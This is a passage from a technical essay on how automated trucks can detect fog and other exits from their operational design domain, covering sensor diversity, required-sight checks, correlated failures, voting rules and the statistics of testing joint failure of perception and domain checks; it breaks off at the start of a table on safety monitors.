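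The only weather instrument listed for Drive Pilot is a road moisture sensor in the wheel arch. Mercedes-Benz (2022) says it detects wetness on the road but does not explain how it works. Mercedes-Benz (2021) counts it among the extra sensors it considers indispensable for this level of automation. The sensor can support a decision about wet roads but not one about fog, for which the car probably relies on monitoring its driving sensors. Mercedes-Benz gives no accuracy or threshold for either method. Drive Pilot is therefore evidence that a manufacturer thought a separate instrument worth fitting, but not of how many exits from the operational design domain the instrument detects.

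The company is more explicit about location. Drive Pilot may operate only on certain motorways, and two independent methods check that the car is on one of them. One uses satellite positioning, and the other matches the signs, poles and guardrails that the sensors detect to a detailed map. Fog could hide the landmarks without disturbing the satellite signal.

The narrow ODD also made the weather check easier. According to Mercedes-Benz's *DRIVE PILOT First Responder Interaction Plan*, the US version operates only in daytime, in moderate to heavy traffic and at up to 40 mph, and not in heavy rain, low temperatures or heavy fog. At Germany's initial limit of 60 km/h, a car with the truck's braking and half-second delay stops in about 36 metres. At 130 km/h it would need about 148 metres, so the check would have to classify much lighter fog as dangerous.

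Mercedes-Benz has since paused the system, though none of the reports cited here suggests that the weather sensing failed. auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* reported in early 2026 that the revised S-Class would come without it, partly because the old computers could not handle speeds above 95 km/h. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* adds that the revised EQS also lacks it, and that the company blamed weak demand and high production costs. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that Drive Pilot had come too early and that its narrow operating conditions limited its benefit to customers too much. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* quotes a company spokesperson who expected a more useful system within two or three years. According to Auto.cz, the planned successor should work at up to 130 km/h and in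 more kinds of weather.

### Air France flight 447

Aviation has a well-documented case of sensors failing together because of weather, without any of them being broken. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, concludes that ice crystals had probably obstructed the aircraft's Pitot probes.

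A Pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that measures total pressure $P_t$, which includes the pressure of the oncoming air. Other sensors measure the static pressure $P_s$ of the surrounding air. Ignoring the compression of air at high speed, the airspeed is

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(P_t-P_s)}{\rho}},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air. If ice blocks the tube, $P_t$ can fall and the calculated speed falls with it. On flight 447, the speed on the left display dropped from about 275 to 60 knots. By this formula, the measured pressure difference had fallen to about 5% of its previous value.

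The A330 had three Pitot probes, each supplying a separate computer, and the standby instrument shared a probe with one of those computers. Three heating systems protected the probes from ice, and the investigators found no malfunction in the computers that controlled the heating. The ice crystals exceeded what the probes could withstand. In Preckshot's ranking, three probes measuring the same pressure are the least diverse arrangement. They protect well against one broken probe or heater, but not against a cloud of ice crystals, which reaches all three.

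The flight control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the others, they rejected it and averaged the remaining two. If those two then disagreed, the computers rejected both and switched to a control mode with fewer protections. They also switched if the chosen speed fell by more than 30 knots in a second. This logic works well when one probe fails. But if ice affected two probes equally, the median would be wrong and the computers could reject the only correct speed. A voter could reject the radar in fog in the same way.

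On flight 447, the aircraft detected a problem because the speeds from its three probes disagreed, but comparing them did not give the crew a speed they could trust. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later. Ice caused the loss of reliable speeds, but BEA attributes the accident to a chain of events that also includes inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall.

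Some later aircraft can estimate speed from other quantities. In steady flight the wings' lift equals the aircraft's weight, and lift depends on speed and on the angle at which air meets the wing, called the angle of attack. Solving for speed gives

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2mg}{\rho\,S\,C_L}},$$

where $m$ is the aircraft's mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $S$ the wing area and $C_L$ the lift coefficient, which engineers know as a function of the angle of attack. During manoeuvres, accelerometers supply a correction. The estimate is coarser than a good Pitot reading, but a 10% error in $C_L$ changes the speed by only about 5%. No tube has to stay open, so crystals that block the Pitot probes need not affect the estimate.

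Instruments that use different methods may still share equipment. On the A330, the same three computers controlled the heating of the Pitot probes and the angle-of-attack sensors. A design fault in those computers could let ice affect both, even though one sensor measures pressure and the other an angle.

### Driving into a fog bank

An instrument on the truck measures the air around it, but the danger is farther ahead. Suppose a forward-scatter meter is mounted at the front of the cab and the truck enters a sharp-edged fog bank at 80 km/h. As before, perception detects a stationary car in the fog at 40 metres. The meter takes one second to produce a reliable reading, and the brakes respond half a second later. The truck therefore starts braking for the fog 33 metres after entering it.

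The table shows the speed at which the truck would hit the car. In every column, once perception detects the car, the truck also brakes at 5 m/s² after the same half-second delay.

| Car's distance beyond the edge | No weather check | Meter starts gentle braking at 2 m/s² | Meter starts hard braking at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 52 km/h | 52 km/h | 52 km/h |
| 80 m | 52 km/h | 41 km/h | 19 km/h |
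| 100 m | 52 km/h | 24 km/h | Stops in time |
| 120 m | 52 km/h | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A perfectly accurate meter does not help protect the car at 60 metres, because perception detects the car before the brakes have responded to the meter. Hard braking protects more cars but increases the chance that a vehicle behind runs into the truck. A faster meter would help a little, since each tenth of a second saved gives the truck another 2.2 metres to brake.

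The meter is much more useful where fog thickens gradually. If the optical range falls steadily from 200 to 80 metres over 500 metres of road, a vehicle that starts braking gently at the first reading below the limit stops after about 157 metres, where the optical range is still about 162 metres. Roadside weather stations and reports from vehicles ahead could also warn of sharp-edged fog banks, if one of them has recently measured the same fog.

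### From a weather reading to a safe threshold

The contrast formula shows why a single limit of 200 metres may suit one object and not another. Suppose perception detects an object whenever its remaining contrast exceeds a fixed value. Perception detects the car at 40 metres when the optical range is 80 metres, so the detection distance is half the optical range. At the ODD limit of 200 metres, perception would then detect the car at 100 metres, which is more than the 60 metres the truck needs to stop.

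For a pedestrian whose clothing has half the car's initial contrast, the same formula gives a detection distance of only 27% of the optical range, or 54 metres at the ODD limit. The truck could be inside its ODD, with its meter reading correctly, and still be unable to stop in time. For this pedestrian, the limit should be about 225 metres.

A real network won't follow a fixed contrast rule, so engineers have to measure how its detection distance relates to optical range. They can drive towards cars, pedestrians and debris in fog of known density and record the distance at which perception first detects each object reliably. The limit should be based on the object in the safety case that is hardest to detect, because an average over all objects would hide poor detection of pedestrians. The tests also need to cover dusk, night and wet windscreens, because detection distance can vary widely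 at the same optical range. A new camera or a retrained network requires new tests even if the meter stays the same.

The check needs a margin for the meter's error. If the meter can read up to 20% too high, a true range of 200 metres may appear as 240, so the check has to report "outside" at any reading below 240 metres. If the meter can also read 20% too low, the check will raise some false alarms even when the true range is almost 300 metres. An accuracy figure from a fixed weather station would not be enough to set this margin, because airflow, vibration and spray on a moving truck can all disturb the reading.

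### Combining instruments and keeping them separate

Signal diversity works best when any one instrument can trigger the stop, but this increases false alarms. Five independent checks that each raise a false alarm on 1% of drives would together interrupt nearly 5% of drives. A developer might therefore require two instruments to agree, for example by ignoring the forward-scatter meter unless the humidity is also high. That would suppress false alarms from exhaust fumes in dry air, but also correct alarms in smoke or dust. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla includes crashes in airborne dust, so missing such an alarm is a realistic risk. It is safer to require agreement only in conditions that tests have shown to be harmless.

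The instruments may also depend on the same physical parts or power supply as perception. A rain sensor mounted beside the camera depends on the same windscreen, and condensation on the inside can affect both. A drop in supply voltage could restart the meter and the perception computer together. Preckshot's criteria for containing physical faults include physical separation, electrical isolation and separate power supplies. Drive Pilot has redundant power, according to Mercedes-Benz's *DRIVE PILOT* (2022), but this helps a weather check only if designers connect it so that one electrical fault cannot disable both the check and perception.

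Software needs the same scrutiny. If the meter's readings pass through the perception computer, a crash there could leave the last "clear air" reading in memory, so the check should reject old readings and report "outside" when new ones stop arriving. Running the check and perception as separate programs on one computer is weak protection because, as Preckshot points out, a claim of independence is hard to defend if it relies on the operating system to keep them apart.

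The guide's method of analysis suits the truck well. Analysts divide a system into blocks, assume that all identical blocks fail at once with the most harmful credible output, and examine what protection remains. For the truck, they would assume that everything using the camera reports an empty road and clear weather. The forward-scatter meter protects against that failure if it can still start the stop through its own power supply, computer and connection to the brakes, but not if software can overrule its alarm because the camera image looks clear.

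## Checks that require evidence of clear sight

Dense fog can make a camera image look harmless because it hides anything that would show how little the camera can see. A domain check that raises an alarm only when it recognises fog may therefore miss it. A check can instead report that the truck is inside its operational design domain only while the camera keeps detecting known objects at the truck's stopping distance. If fog hides those objects, the detections stop and the check raises the alarm.

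Most camera-based fog warnings rely on detecting fog rather than on evidence of clear sight. Negru and Nedevschi (2014), in *Assisting Navigation in Homogenous Fog*, use a single camera to detect daytime fog, estimate how far the driver can see and recommend a maximum speed, so the recommendation depends on recognising the fog.

Railway engineers have long preferred to make movement depend on a continuing signal. The US regulation *49 C.F.R. § 236.786 Principle, closed circuit* describes a circuit that normally carries current and, when interrupted, puts the controlled function in "its most restrictive condition". A companion rule, *Design of control circuits on closed circuit principle* (1968), requires this for nearly all control circuits that affect train safety, so a broken wire stops a train just as an occupied track does.

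A required-sight check applies the same principle to the truck. In the fog bank behind the hilltop, the visibility network reports "inside", but the required-sight check looks for lane markings and posts, finds too few, and reports "outside". It would do the same for grease, saturation or a black frame, so its designers don't have to predict every cause of blindness, but it cannot identify which cause occurred.

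### How far the truck must see

The truck should be able to stop within the stretch of road that it last saw to be clear. Let $v$ be its speed, $t_c$ the longest time the check takes to raise an alarm after sight is lost, $t_b$ the delay before the brakes respond, and $a$ the braking. The required sight distance is

$$D = v\,(t_c + t_b) + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With the truck's usual half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², a check that takes one second needs 83 metres at 80 km/h. On a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², the same check needs 116 metres. The formula covers only stationary obstacles, because a person could still step into the lane after the truck has lost sight of the lane.

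*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, sets minimum forward detection ranges in a similar way. It requires 60 metres at 80 km/h and 90 metres at 100 km/h, based on braking at 5 m/s². Above 60 km/h, these distances leave roughly half a second before braking starts, which is too little for a check that takes one second. The regulation also requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range.

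The regulation calls for self-checks "at all times" to confirm the declared detection range. Its example of such a check is weak, because the system only has to detect an object at that distance at least once after the vehicle starts. Detecting a sign in clear air outside the depot does not show that the system can see that far in fog an hour later. A separate paragraph requires strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the range, but does not prescribe how.

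Regulators may not set a table of distances for driverless trucks. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describe the drafts as relying more on safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, so a truck's makers would probably have to justify their own value of $D$.

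### Choosing references and measuring how often the camera detects them

A useful reference has a known position at least $D$ metres ahead, and the camera should nearly always detect it in clear air. Detecting a nearer reference shows only that the truck can see that far. Mapped signs, marker posts and lane markings could serve as references.

Bends and crests can hide a reference even in perfect weather. *On the Diagnostic of Road Pathway Visibility* (Charbonnier and Tarel, 2016) describes survey vehicles that build a three-dimensional model of the road from stereo cameras or lidar. Simulated targets are then placed in the model to find the greatest distance at which the road's shape leaves them visible. The truck's developers could use such a survey to list the references that the camera should detect from each point on the route. Where the road's shape hides everything beyond 50 metres,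 the truck has to slow down whatever the weather.

Traffic can also hide references. *Sensor Visibility Estimation* (2022) argues that software must be able to tell whether a missing detection means the object is absent or in a blind spot, and finds far less research on this than on object detection. If a lorry hides a sign from the truck, the missing sign should not count as evidence of either fog or clear sight, so the check needs another reference. The lorry itself could be that reference if radar confirms its distance.

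The references must be detected by the same sensor that perception relies on to find obstacles. Radar can detect a guardrail post through fog, so a check that accepted radar detections would keep reporting "inside" while the camera detected nothing.

On a vehicle that relies on lidar, the road surface can serve as a reference. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) found fewer lidar returns from the ground in fog and in rain than in dry conditions. In fog, this loss of returns is what a check for clear sight should detect. In rain, however, puddles deflect the beam, so a check based on ground returns might raise false alarms on a wet road after the air has cleared.

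Engineers then have to measure how often the sensor detects each kind of reference at distance $D$, in clear air and in degraded air. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) offers a suitable measure, the farthest distance at which a system reliably detects an object, given chosen requirements for quality and probability. The paper's test data cover clear and rainy weather by day, under streetlights and at night, so a developer would still need recordings in fog.

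Those recordings should include low sun. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that fog density and the sun's altitude affected detection more than the other weather parameters. In one case with a partly blocked view, a group of detection models produced confident detections only within 13.55 metres, which the paper describes as potentially unsafe at 30 mph. A vehicle with the truck's braking and half-second delay needs about 25 metres to stop from that speed.

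### An example with ten references

Suppose that each test compares one camera image with ten mapped references, such as six lane-marking dashes, three posts and a sign, all between 85 and 130 metres ahead. The camera detects each reference with probability 0.95 in clear air and 0.30 in fog. If the sightings are independent, the probability of detecting exactly $k$ of the ten is

$$P(k) = \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k},$$

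where $p$ is 0.95 or 0.30. Adding up the relevant values of $k$ gives the error rates for each threshold.

| Alarm if the camera detects fewer than | False alarms per test | Missed exits per test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0003% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 4.7% |
| 7 | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 0.16% |
| 9 | 8.6% | 0.01% |

A threshold of seven gives a false alarm rate of only 0.1% per test, but if the truck runs the test twice a second, that means about seven false alarms an hour, which no operator would accept.

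The developers could require two failed tests in a row. The two tests take up to one second after sight is lost, which the 83 metres already includes. If the tests are independent, false alarms fall to about one every 130 hours. The chance that the truck enters fog and gets no alarm within that second rises from 1.1% to 2.1%. In practice false alarms would fall less, because the truck moves only 11 metres between tests and most of the references stay the same, so a post that a parked van hides in one image is probably hidden in the next.

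The missed-exit rate also depends on how thick the fog is. If light fog lowers the detection probability only to 0.70, the camera still detects seven or more references in 65% of tests. At 0.50 this falls to 17%, and at 0.10 to about one test in 100,000. The check therefore becomes more reliable as sight gets worse, unlike the truck's visibility network. It is poor at distinguishing an optical range of 190 metres from one of 210, so an ODD that states its limit as an optical range also needs a visibility meter, unless the limit is restated as sight distance.

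### What correlated sightings do to the figures

The ten sightings are unlikely to be independent. In clear air, an overtaking lorry can hide several references at once, and a positioning error can make the software look for all ten in the wrong place. Suppose that such an event lowers the detection probability to 0.40 for every reference on 4% of tests in clear air. If the probability is about 0.973 on the other tests, the average is still 0.95, but the false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 3.8%.

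Missed exits increase for a similar reason. Suppose that on 10% of tests in fog, software fills in objects from the map and reports each reference with probability 0.80. On the other tests, the probability is about 0.244, which keeps the average at 0.30. The missed-exit rate then rises from 1.1% to 9.1%.

These assumptions are not extreme, since the correlation between any two sightings is only about 0.27 in clear air and 0.13 in fog. If the camera always detected either all ten references or none, the ten would be equivalent to a single reference, with 5% false alarms and 30% missed exits.

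Raising the threshold from seven sightings to eight helps only a little, lowering missed exits from 9.1% to 6.8% and raising false alarms from 3.8% to 4.1%. With a hundred references and a threshold of seventy, false alarms would stay near 4% and missed exits near 10%, because the shared causes would affect all hundred references. Developers therefore need to record which references the camera detects together, as well as how often it detects each one.

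### A visibility monitor based on road signs

The idea of judging visibility from objects at known distances dates back to at least 1999, the priority date of the patent *Method of visibility determination* (European Patent Office, 2006). The patent's method uses radar or lidar to measure an object's distance and a video camera to measure its contrast.

*Road Sign-Aided Estimation of Visibility Conditions* (Belaroussi and Gruyer, 2015) describes the published method most similar to the truck's check. The method combines a camera with a digital map. Software looks for road signs in each image, matches them to the map, and uses the vehicle's position to work out how far away each sign was when first detected. Belaroussi and Gruyer had measured how fog shortens the detector's operating range, the distance within which it finds a sign more than 80% of the time. A sign first detected at 100 metres,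 for example, implies a visibility of about 250 metres. The method then groups the measurements, discards outliers and averages the rest.

They tested it on synthetic images of a road with uniform fog. The table gives five of their results.

| True visibility | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 72 m |
| 150 m | 172 m |
| 200 m | 218 m |
| 250 m | 245 m |
| 300 m | 285 m |

The errors are no larger than 28 metres, which is impressive for one camera. But at the truck's limit, the method errs on the unsafe side by overestimating visibility. A truck using it would read 200 metres when the true visibility was about 180, based on interpolation between the results for 150 and 200 metres.

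A bigger problem is that each estimate takes far too long to respond to a fog bank. It draws on 504 images taken 5 metres apart, or about 2.5 kilometres of road, which the truck would need nearly two minutes to cover at 80 km/h. The study also gives no rates of false alarms or missed exits from the operational design domain.

In this method, a measurement begins when the camera detects a sign. If fog is so thick that the camera misses a sign, it records no measurement for that sign, and the estimate still relies on earlier ones. With a small software change, the same camera and map could support a required-sight check. The software would also count signs that the camera should have detected by a given distance but did not, and would treat a missing sign as a reason to stop.

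### How the evidence can mislead

**Signs are too easy to see to confirm that perception can detect pedestrians.** Under the fixed-contrast rule used earlier, perception detects a car at 50% of the optical range, a pedestrian with half the car's contrast at 27%, and a bright sign with twice the car's contrast at 73%. Detecting a sign at 83 metres therefore shows only that the optical range is at least 113 metres. If the range is 113 metres, perception would not detect the pedestrian until about 30 metres. The camera would have to detect the sign at about 225 metres to show that perception could detect the pedestrian at 83 metres. The difference in visibility is larger at night, because reflective signs send headlamp light back towards the truck and dark clothing does not.

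Worn lane markings and grey posts are better references for this reason. The check could also measure each reference's contrast instead of just recording that the camera detected it. Either way, engineers should put a dark-clothed dummy at distance $D$ in real fog and count the references the camera detects when perception begins to miss the dummy.

Map knowledge can lead software to report references that the camera did not detect. Lane software often continues a line through a gap, which is sensible for steering, and software may accept very faint evidence of a post where the map shows one. If the software fills in half the references that the camera fails to detect in fog, the apparent detection probability rises from 0.30 to 0.65, and the check misses 51% of exits. Belaroussi and Gruyer's method gives some protection because the detector searches the image before the software consults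 the map.

Developers could also add decoys, references that appear in the check's copy of the map but not on the road. Software that falsely reports half of the references it cannot see would report at least one of three decoys in seven out of eight tests. A frozen image would continue to show the same references, so the check should also confirm that each reference moves through the image as the truck approaches it.

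Glare may hide only part of the view. If low sun hides the three references nearest the truck's lane and leaves the other seven visible, the camera detects all seven in 70% of tests, and the check then raises no alarm even though the most important part of the road is hidden. One remedy is to divide the view into left, centre and right, with three, four and three references, and to raise the alarm whenever the camera detects none in one part. If sightings are independent, this adds only about 0.02 percentage points to the false alarm rate. Glare that leaves one reference visible in the centre would still not trigger this alarm, so the centre may need a stricter rule.

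Some roads have no usable references at the required distance. Snow covers lane markings, roadworks remove them, and a map may be out of date. If the check treats this as loss of sight, as it should, the truck will slow or stop even in clear air. The developers can leave such roads out of the ODD or lower the speed to match the available references. If the farthest usable reference is 40 metres away, the formula for $D$ gives a maximum speed of about 50 km/h. Suspending the check where references are scarce would remove its protection, though developers will be tempted to do so.

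### Combining several checks

A required-sight check has enough weaknesses that a truck should also carry other checks, such as a visibility meter. The designers must then decide what happens when the checks disagree. Suppose the truck has three checks, each of which misses 10% of exits from the ODD and raises a false alarm on 1% of drives inside it. If each check has miss rate $m$ and failures are independent, the truck misses an exit with probability $m^3$ when one alarm is enough, and $3m^2(1-m) + m^3$ when two are required.

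Now suppose that two of the three checks are classifiers that read the driving camera, and the third is a visibility meter. Fog with low sun blinds both classifiers on 8% of exits from the operational design domain. Their other misses are independent, and each check still misses 10% of exits overall.

| Rule | False alarms, if independent | Missed exits, if independent | Missed exits, with two classifiers blinded together |
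|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Any alarm is enough | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 2.8% | 8.4% |

When failures are independent, majority voting cuts missed exits to less than a third of the single check's rate and nearly eliminates false alarms. But when the classifiers share a cause of blindness, the vote is barely better than the meter alone. On 7.2% of exits, the meter detects the fog and the two blinded classifiers outvote it.

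Accepting an alarm from any one check keeps missed exits below 1% but at worst triples the false alarms, to 3%. The total will be lower if the same harmless conditions, such as exhaust fumes, set off several checks at once.

A single alarm could slow the truck to 50 km/h, a speed from which it can stop within its 40-metre perception range in the fog bank, and two alarms could trigger a full stop. An unnecessary slowdown on a motorway is less disruptive than an unnecessary stop, though a slow truck is also a hazard to the traffic behind it. The regulation on lane keeping lists reducing speed among the possible responses to poor visibility.

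If a manufacturer insists on voting, checks that share a camera should share one vote, which counts as an alarm if either check raises one. The manufacturer could also replace one classifier with a required-sight check. If the new check also misses 10% of exits, but no more often when the camera is blind, the majority vote's missed-exit rate falls from 8.4% back to 2.8%. Under any of these rules, a missing result should count as an alarm.

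## Testing a claim of independence

Independence alone is a poor safety target because two functions that fail independently can still fail together too often. Functions that share causes can also be safe if one of them hardly ever fails. The truck's makers should therefore claim a maximum rate of joint failure, such as fewer than one in 10,000 drives outside the ODD. Engineers can test that claim without knowing which causes the two functions share.

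### The procedure

1. Define one test as one drive from permitted conditions into forbidden ones, towards a real object such as a parked car or a dummy. On an empty road, perception has nothing to miss.
2. Decide in advance what counts as a failure. Perception might fail if it detects the object too late for the truck to stop, and the check if it has not reported "outside" one second after the truck crosses the limit.
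3. Split the forbidden conditions into groups by type and severity.
4. Record the raw output of every sensor, the true weather and the object's true position.
5. Run both functions on the same recordings, in the versions that the truck will carry.
6. In each group, count the drives on which neither function fails, only perception fails, only the check fails, and both fail.
7. Report the joint rate for each group with an upper confidence limit.

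Testing operational design domain sensing and task perception on separate recordings would give the failure rate of each, but not the rate at which both fail together. Werling and colleagues record all sensor inputs and the true situation during their track experiments, so they can test each new software version without repeating the drives. However, a recording cannot show how a different exposure setting would have changed the images.

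The table shows invented results for 1,000 drives in each of four groups. The upper limits have 95% confidence, so if the true rate were higher than the limit, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Condition | Share of real exits | Neither fails | Only perception fails | Only the check fails | Both fail | Upper limit on joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, optical range 80–200 m | 70% | 975 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0.30% |
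| Fog, below 80 m | 20% | 930 | 45 | 20 | 5 | 1.05% |
| Heavy rain | 8% | 940 | 40 | 18 | 2 | 0.63% |
| Low sun in fog | 2% | 450 | 180 | 170 | 200 | 22% |

In low sun, perception fails on 380 drives and the check fails on 370. If these failures were independent, both would occur on about 141 drives. Both occur on 200, which suggests a shared cause that varies among the low-sun drives, such as dirt on the windscreen.

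### Averages that hide a bad group

Suppose the makers had claimed only that both functions fail together on fewer than 1% of exits. The joint rate in the table, weighted by the share of real exits, is 0.52%, and the weighted upper limits add up to 0.91%, so the claim passes. Yet in low sun, the truck has no working protection on one exit in five. If an operator put it on an east–west route at sunrise, and low sun rose from 2% to 10% of exits, replacing some of the lighter fog, the weighted joint rate would be 2.1%.

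Adding up the raw counts would be even worse. Both functions failed on 207 of the 4,000 drives, or 5.2%, but that figure depends on how many drives the engineers chose to record in each group. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) gives the example of software that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% if the test images are mostly cats, 86% if they are mostly dogs, and 90.7% if they match the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany. He recommends sampling the conditions in proportion to how often they occur, or reweighting the results afterwards.

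But reweighting does not protect a small group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a railway system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about at the limit, although the system misses dark-skinned people twice as often as allowed. Wiesbrock therefore requires the target rate in each group. The truck's makers should require it in each weather condition, or at least set a maximum for the worst condition as well as for the average.

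Wiesbrock proposes splitting the groups until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but admits that this is hardly possible in practice. Every extra group also needs its own drives. A sensible compromise is to split first by causes that the check and perception share.

### Ground truth from outside the vehicle

To fill in the table, engineers need to know whether the truck had actually left its ODD and where the object was. If annotators take either fact from the truck's camera images, their labelling errors can hide the failures the test should count.

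A fog chamber solves the first problem because its operators set and measure the visibility. On a road, a visibility meter beside the lane can measure it for vehicles passing close to the meter. For the second problem, people can place cars and dummies at surveyed positions, so nobody has to find them in the images.

The weather has to be measured close to where and when the truck is driving. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* describes tests of a pedestrian detector in a French fog chamber set to an optical range of 23 metres. The detector's score was about 15% lower than at 23 metres when the range drifted down to between 19 and 21 metres, and about 9% higher at 24 to 26 metres. A reading from a weather station several kilometres away could easily put a drive in the wrong severity group.

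If the trucks save a recording only when the check reports "outside", their fleet logs omit the exits the check missed. Also saving recordings when perception reports trouble can still miss joint failures, because both functions may report nothing. Searching the data later is also hard, as Tesla's labelling limits showed. A better trigger, independent of both functions, is a roadside meter that reads below the limit as the truck passes.

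### Chambers, simulators and added fog

Thick fog is so rare on the road that most developers will want to create some of it themselves. The main sources have different weaknesses in a joint test:

| Source | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fog chamber | Real droplets at a measured density | Little space, few scenes, no motorway traffic |
| Simulator | Unlimited drives with exact ground truth | Only the shared causes that its developers included |
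| Fog added to clear recordings | Real roads, with objects that annotators can see in the clear version | The fog may look wrong to either function |
| Road data | Real weather, including unexpected combinations | Few cases, and ground truth is hard to obtain |

PRISSMA, a French research project, lists controlled bad-weather test sites in France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The French chamber is only about 30 metres long, too short for the truck's 60-metre stopping distance. Engineers can partly compensate by using denser fog, because the contrast that remains depends on distance divided by optical range. A car 20 metres away in fog with a 27-metre optical range keeps about 11% of its contrast, the same as a car 60 metres away in the truck's fog bank, where the optical range is 80 metres. The nearer car also looks three times as large, so the test needs a one-third scale model. This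 method works for cameras in daylight, but not for lidar or radar, whose echoes weaken with distance even without fog.

Tests in the French chamber compared physical fog directly with computed fog. The researchers filmed 100 pedestrians in clear air and in fog, then used the contrast formula to add fog to the clear images. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.56 in the chamber's fog and 0.50 or 0.51 in the added fog, depending on how they set the visibility. The added fog also looked denser. It therefore gives a cautious estimate of perception performance, but perhaps an optimistic one for the domain check, since denser-looking fog may be easier to recognise. The estimated joint failure rate could therefore be too high or too low.

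Training experiments are a further reason for caution. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained only on artificial fog did slightly worse in real fog than one trained without fog. Training differs from testing, but the result suggests that the artificial images lacked some property of real fog that affects detection. But the evidence is mixed. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) cites earlier work in which artificial snow and fog degraded object detection about as much as real weather did, and other work in which training on artificial fog improved results on real foggy scenes.

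Simulated data can also build in the independence being tested. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, degrades camera and lidar data at three fog densities but deliberately leaves radar data unchanged. If engineers used it to test camera perception alongside a radar-based check, fog could not affect both, even if real fog would. Its developers advise validating any result on real measurements.

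Real test sets are often too small to show whether the two functions fail independently. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions Foggy Driving, a set of 101 images. Even if those images were independent and showed no joint failures, the true joint failure rate could still be as high as 2.9%. Artificial fog can help engineers find conditions in which both functions fail. Before using it to estimate a rate, they should compare all four counts on matched real and artificial drives, because a good match for perception alone does not show a good match for the check.

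### How many drives a claim needs

If the true joint rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no joint failure in $n$ independent drives is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

To support a joint failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, engineers need 29,956 drives outside the ODD without a joint failure. If the test allows one failure, they need about 47,400 drives, and if it allows two, about 63,000. They have to choose the number of allowed failures before testing starts. If they repair the software after a failure, the earlier drives no longer count because they were made with a different system.

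A good system can also fail this test by bad luck. If its true rate is half the permitted one, 30,000 drives will pass without a joint failure only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a fairer test. With a true rate $p$ and a permitted rate $p_0$, and a 5% chance of either wrong verdict, it becomes

$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p(1-p)} + 1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}{p_0-p}\right)^2.$$

For $p_0 = 1/10{,}000$ and $p = 1/20{,}000$, that is about 315,000 drives.

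Multiplying separate failure rates, as Mobileye and Intel did, is appealing because it requires far fewer drives. For the truck, 300 drives without any failure would support a failure rate of 1% for each function, and multiplying gives a joint rate of 1 in 10,000. Checking whether multiplying was right would take another 29,700 drives.

Looking only at the drives on which perception fails does not greatly reduce the number of drives needed. If perception fails on 1% of exits, the check may miss at most 1% of those, and 300 perception failures without a missed exit would be enough. But collecting 300 such failures takes about 30,000 drives, unless engineers can provoke the different kinds of failure in the proportions that occur on the road. Werling and colleagues describe a possible approach, in which a rare traffic situation is restaged 1,000 times on a test track, with speeds and positions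 drawn at random from the distribution that the customer fleet encounters.

Video frames do not multiply the evidence. A 20-second approach at 19 frames a second yields 380 images of the same car through the same fog and windscreen. If $m$ images come from one drive and their results have correlation $\rho$, they are worth about

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. With $\rho = 0.9$, the 380 images are worth 1.1 tests. A supplier with 30,000 images from 79 drives then has the equivalent of about 88 tests, and a result without failures supports only a joint rate below 3.4%. Ten trucks that pass through one fog bank on the same morning are also closer to one test than to ten.

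The chamber tests show the same effect. They produced over 110,000 images in the lighter fog, but of only 100 people. The detector's score varied by about 30% with two people instead of 100, and by less than 10% with 15. Reducing the recordings to about one image a second changed the score by only about 1%. The researchers criticise current standards for using a single certified dummy, and a joint test that repeats one dummy 30,000 times would deserve the same criticism.

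### A better driver with a less effective monitor

If a system passes a joint test, that is weak evidence that its next software version would pass. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied what happens to a safety monitor when the system it supervises keeps learning. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car in a town and saved it at five stages, C1 to C5. The monitor used lidar, which the network did not, and its software involved no machine learning. It braked if the car was going too fast for its distance from an obstacle.

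Each version of the network drove 2,400 scenarios, covering 150 routes, each at four levels of traffic with four random variations. The researchers first let the network drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the recorded run and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, C2 and C5 | Coverage, C2 and C5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, C2 and C5 |
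|---|---|---|---|
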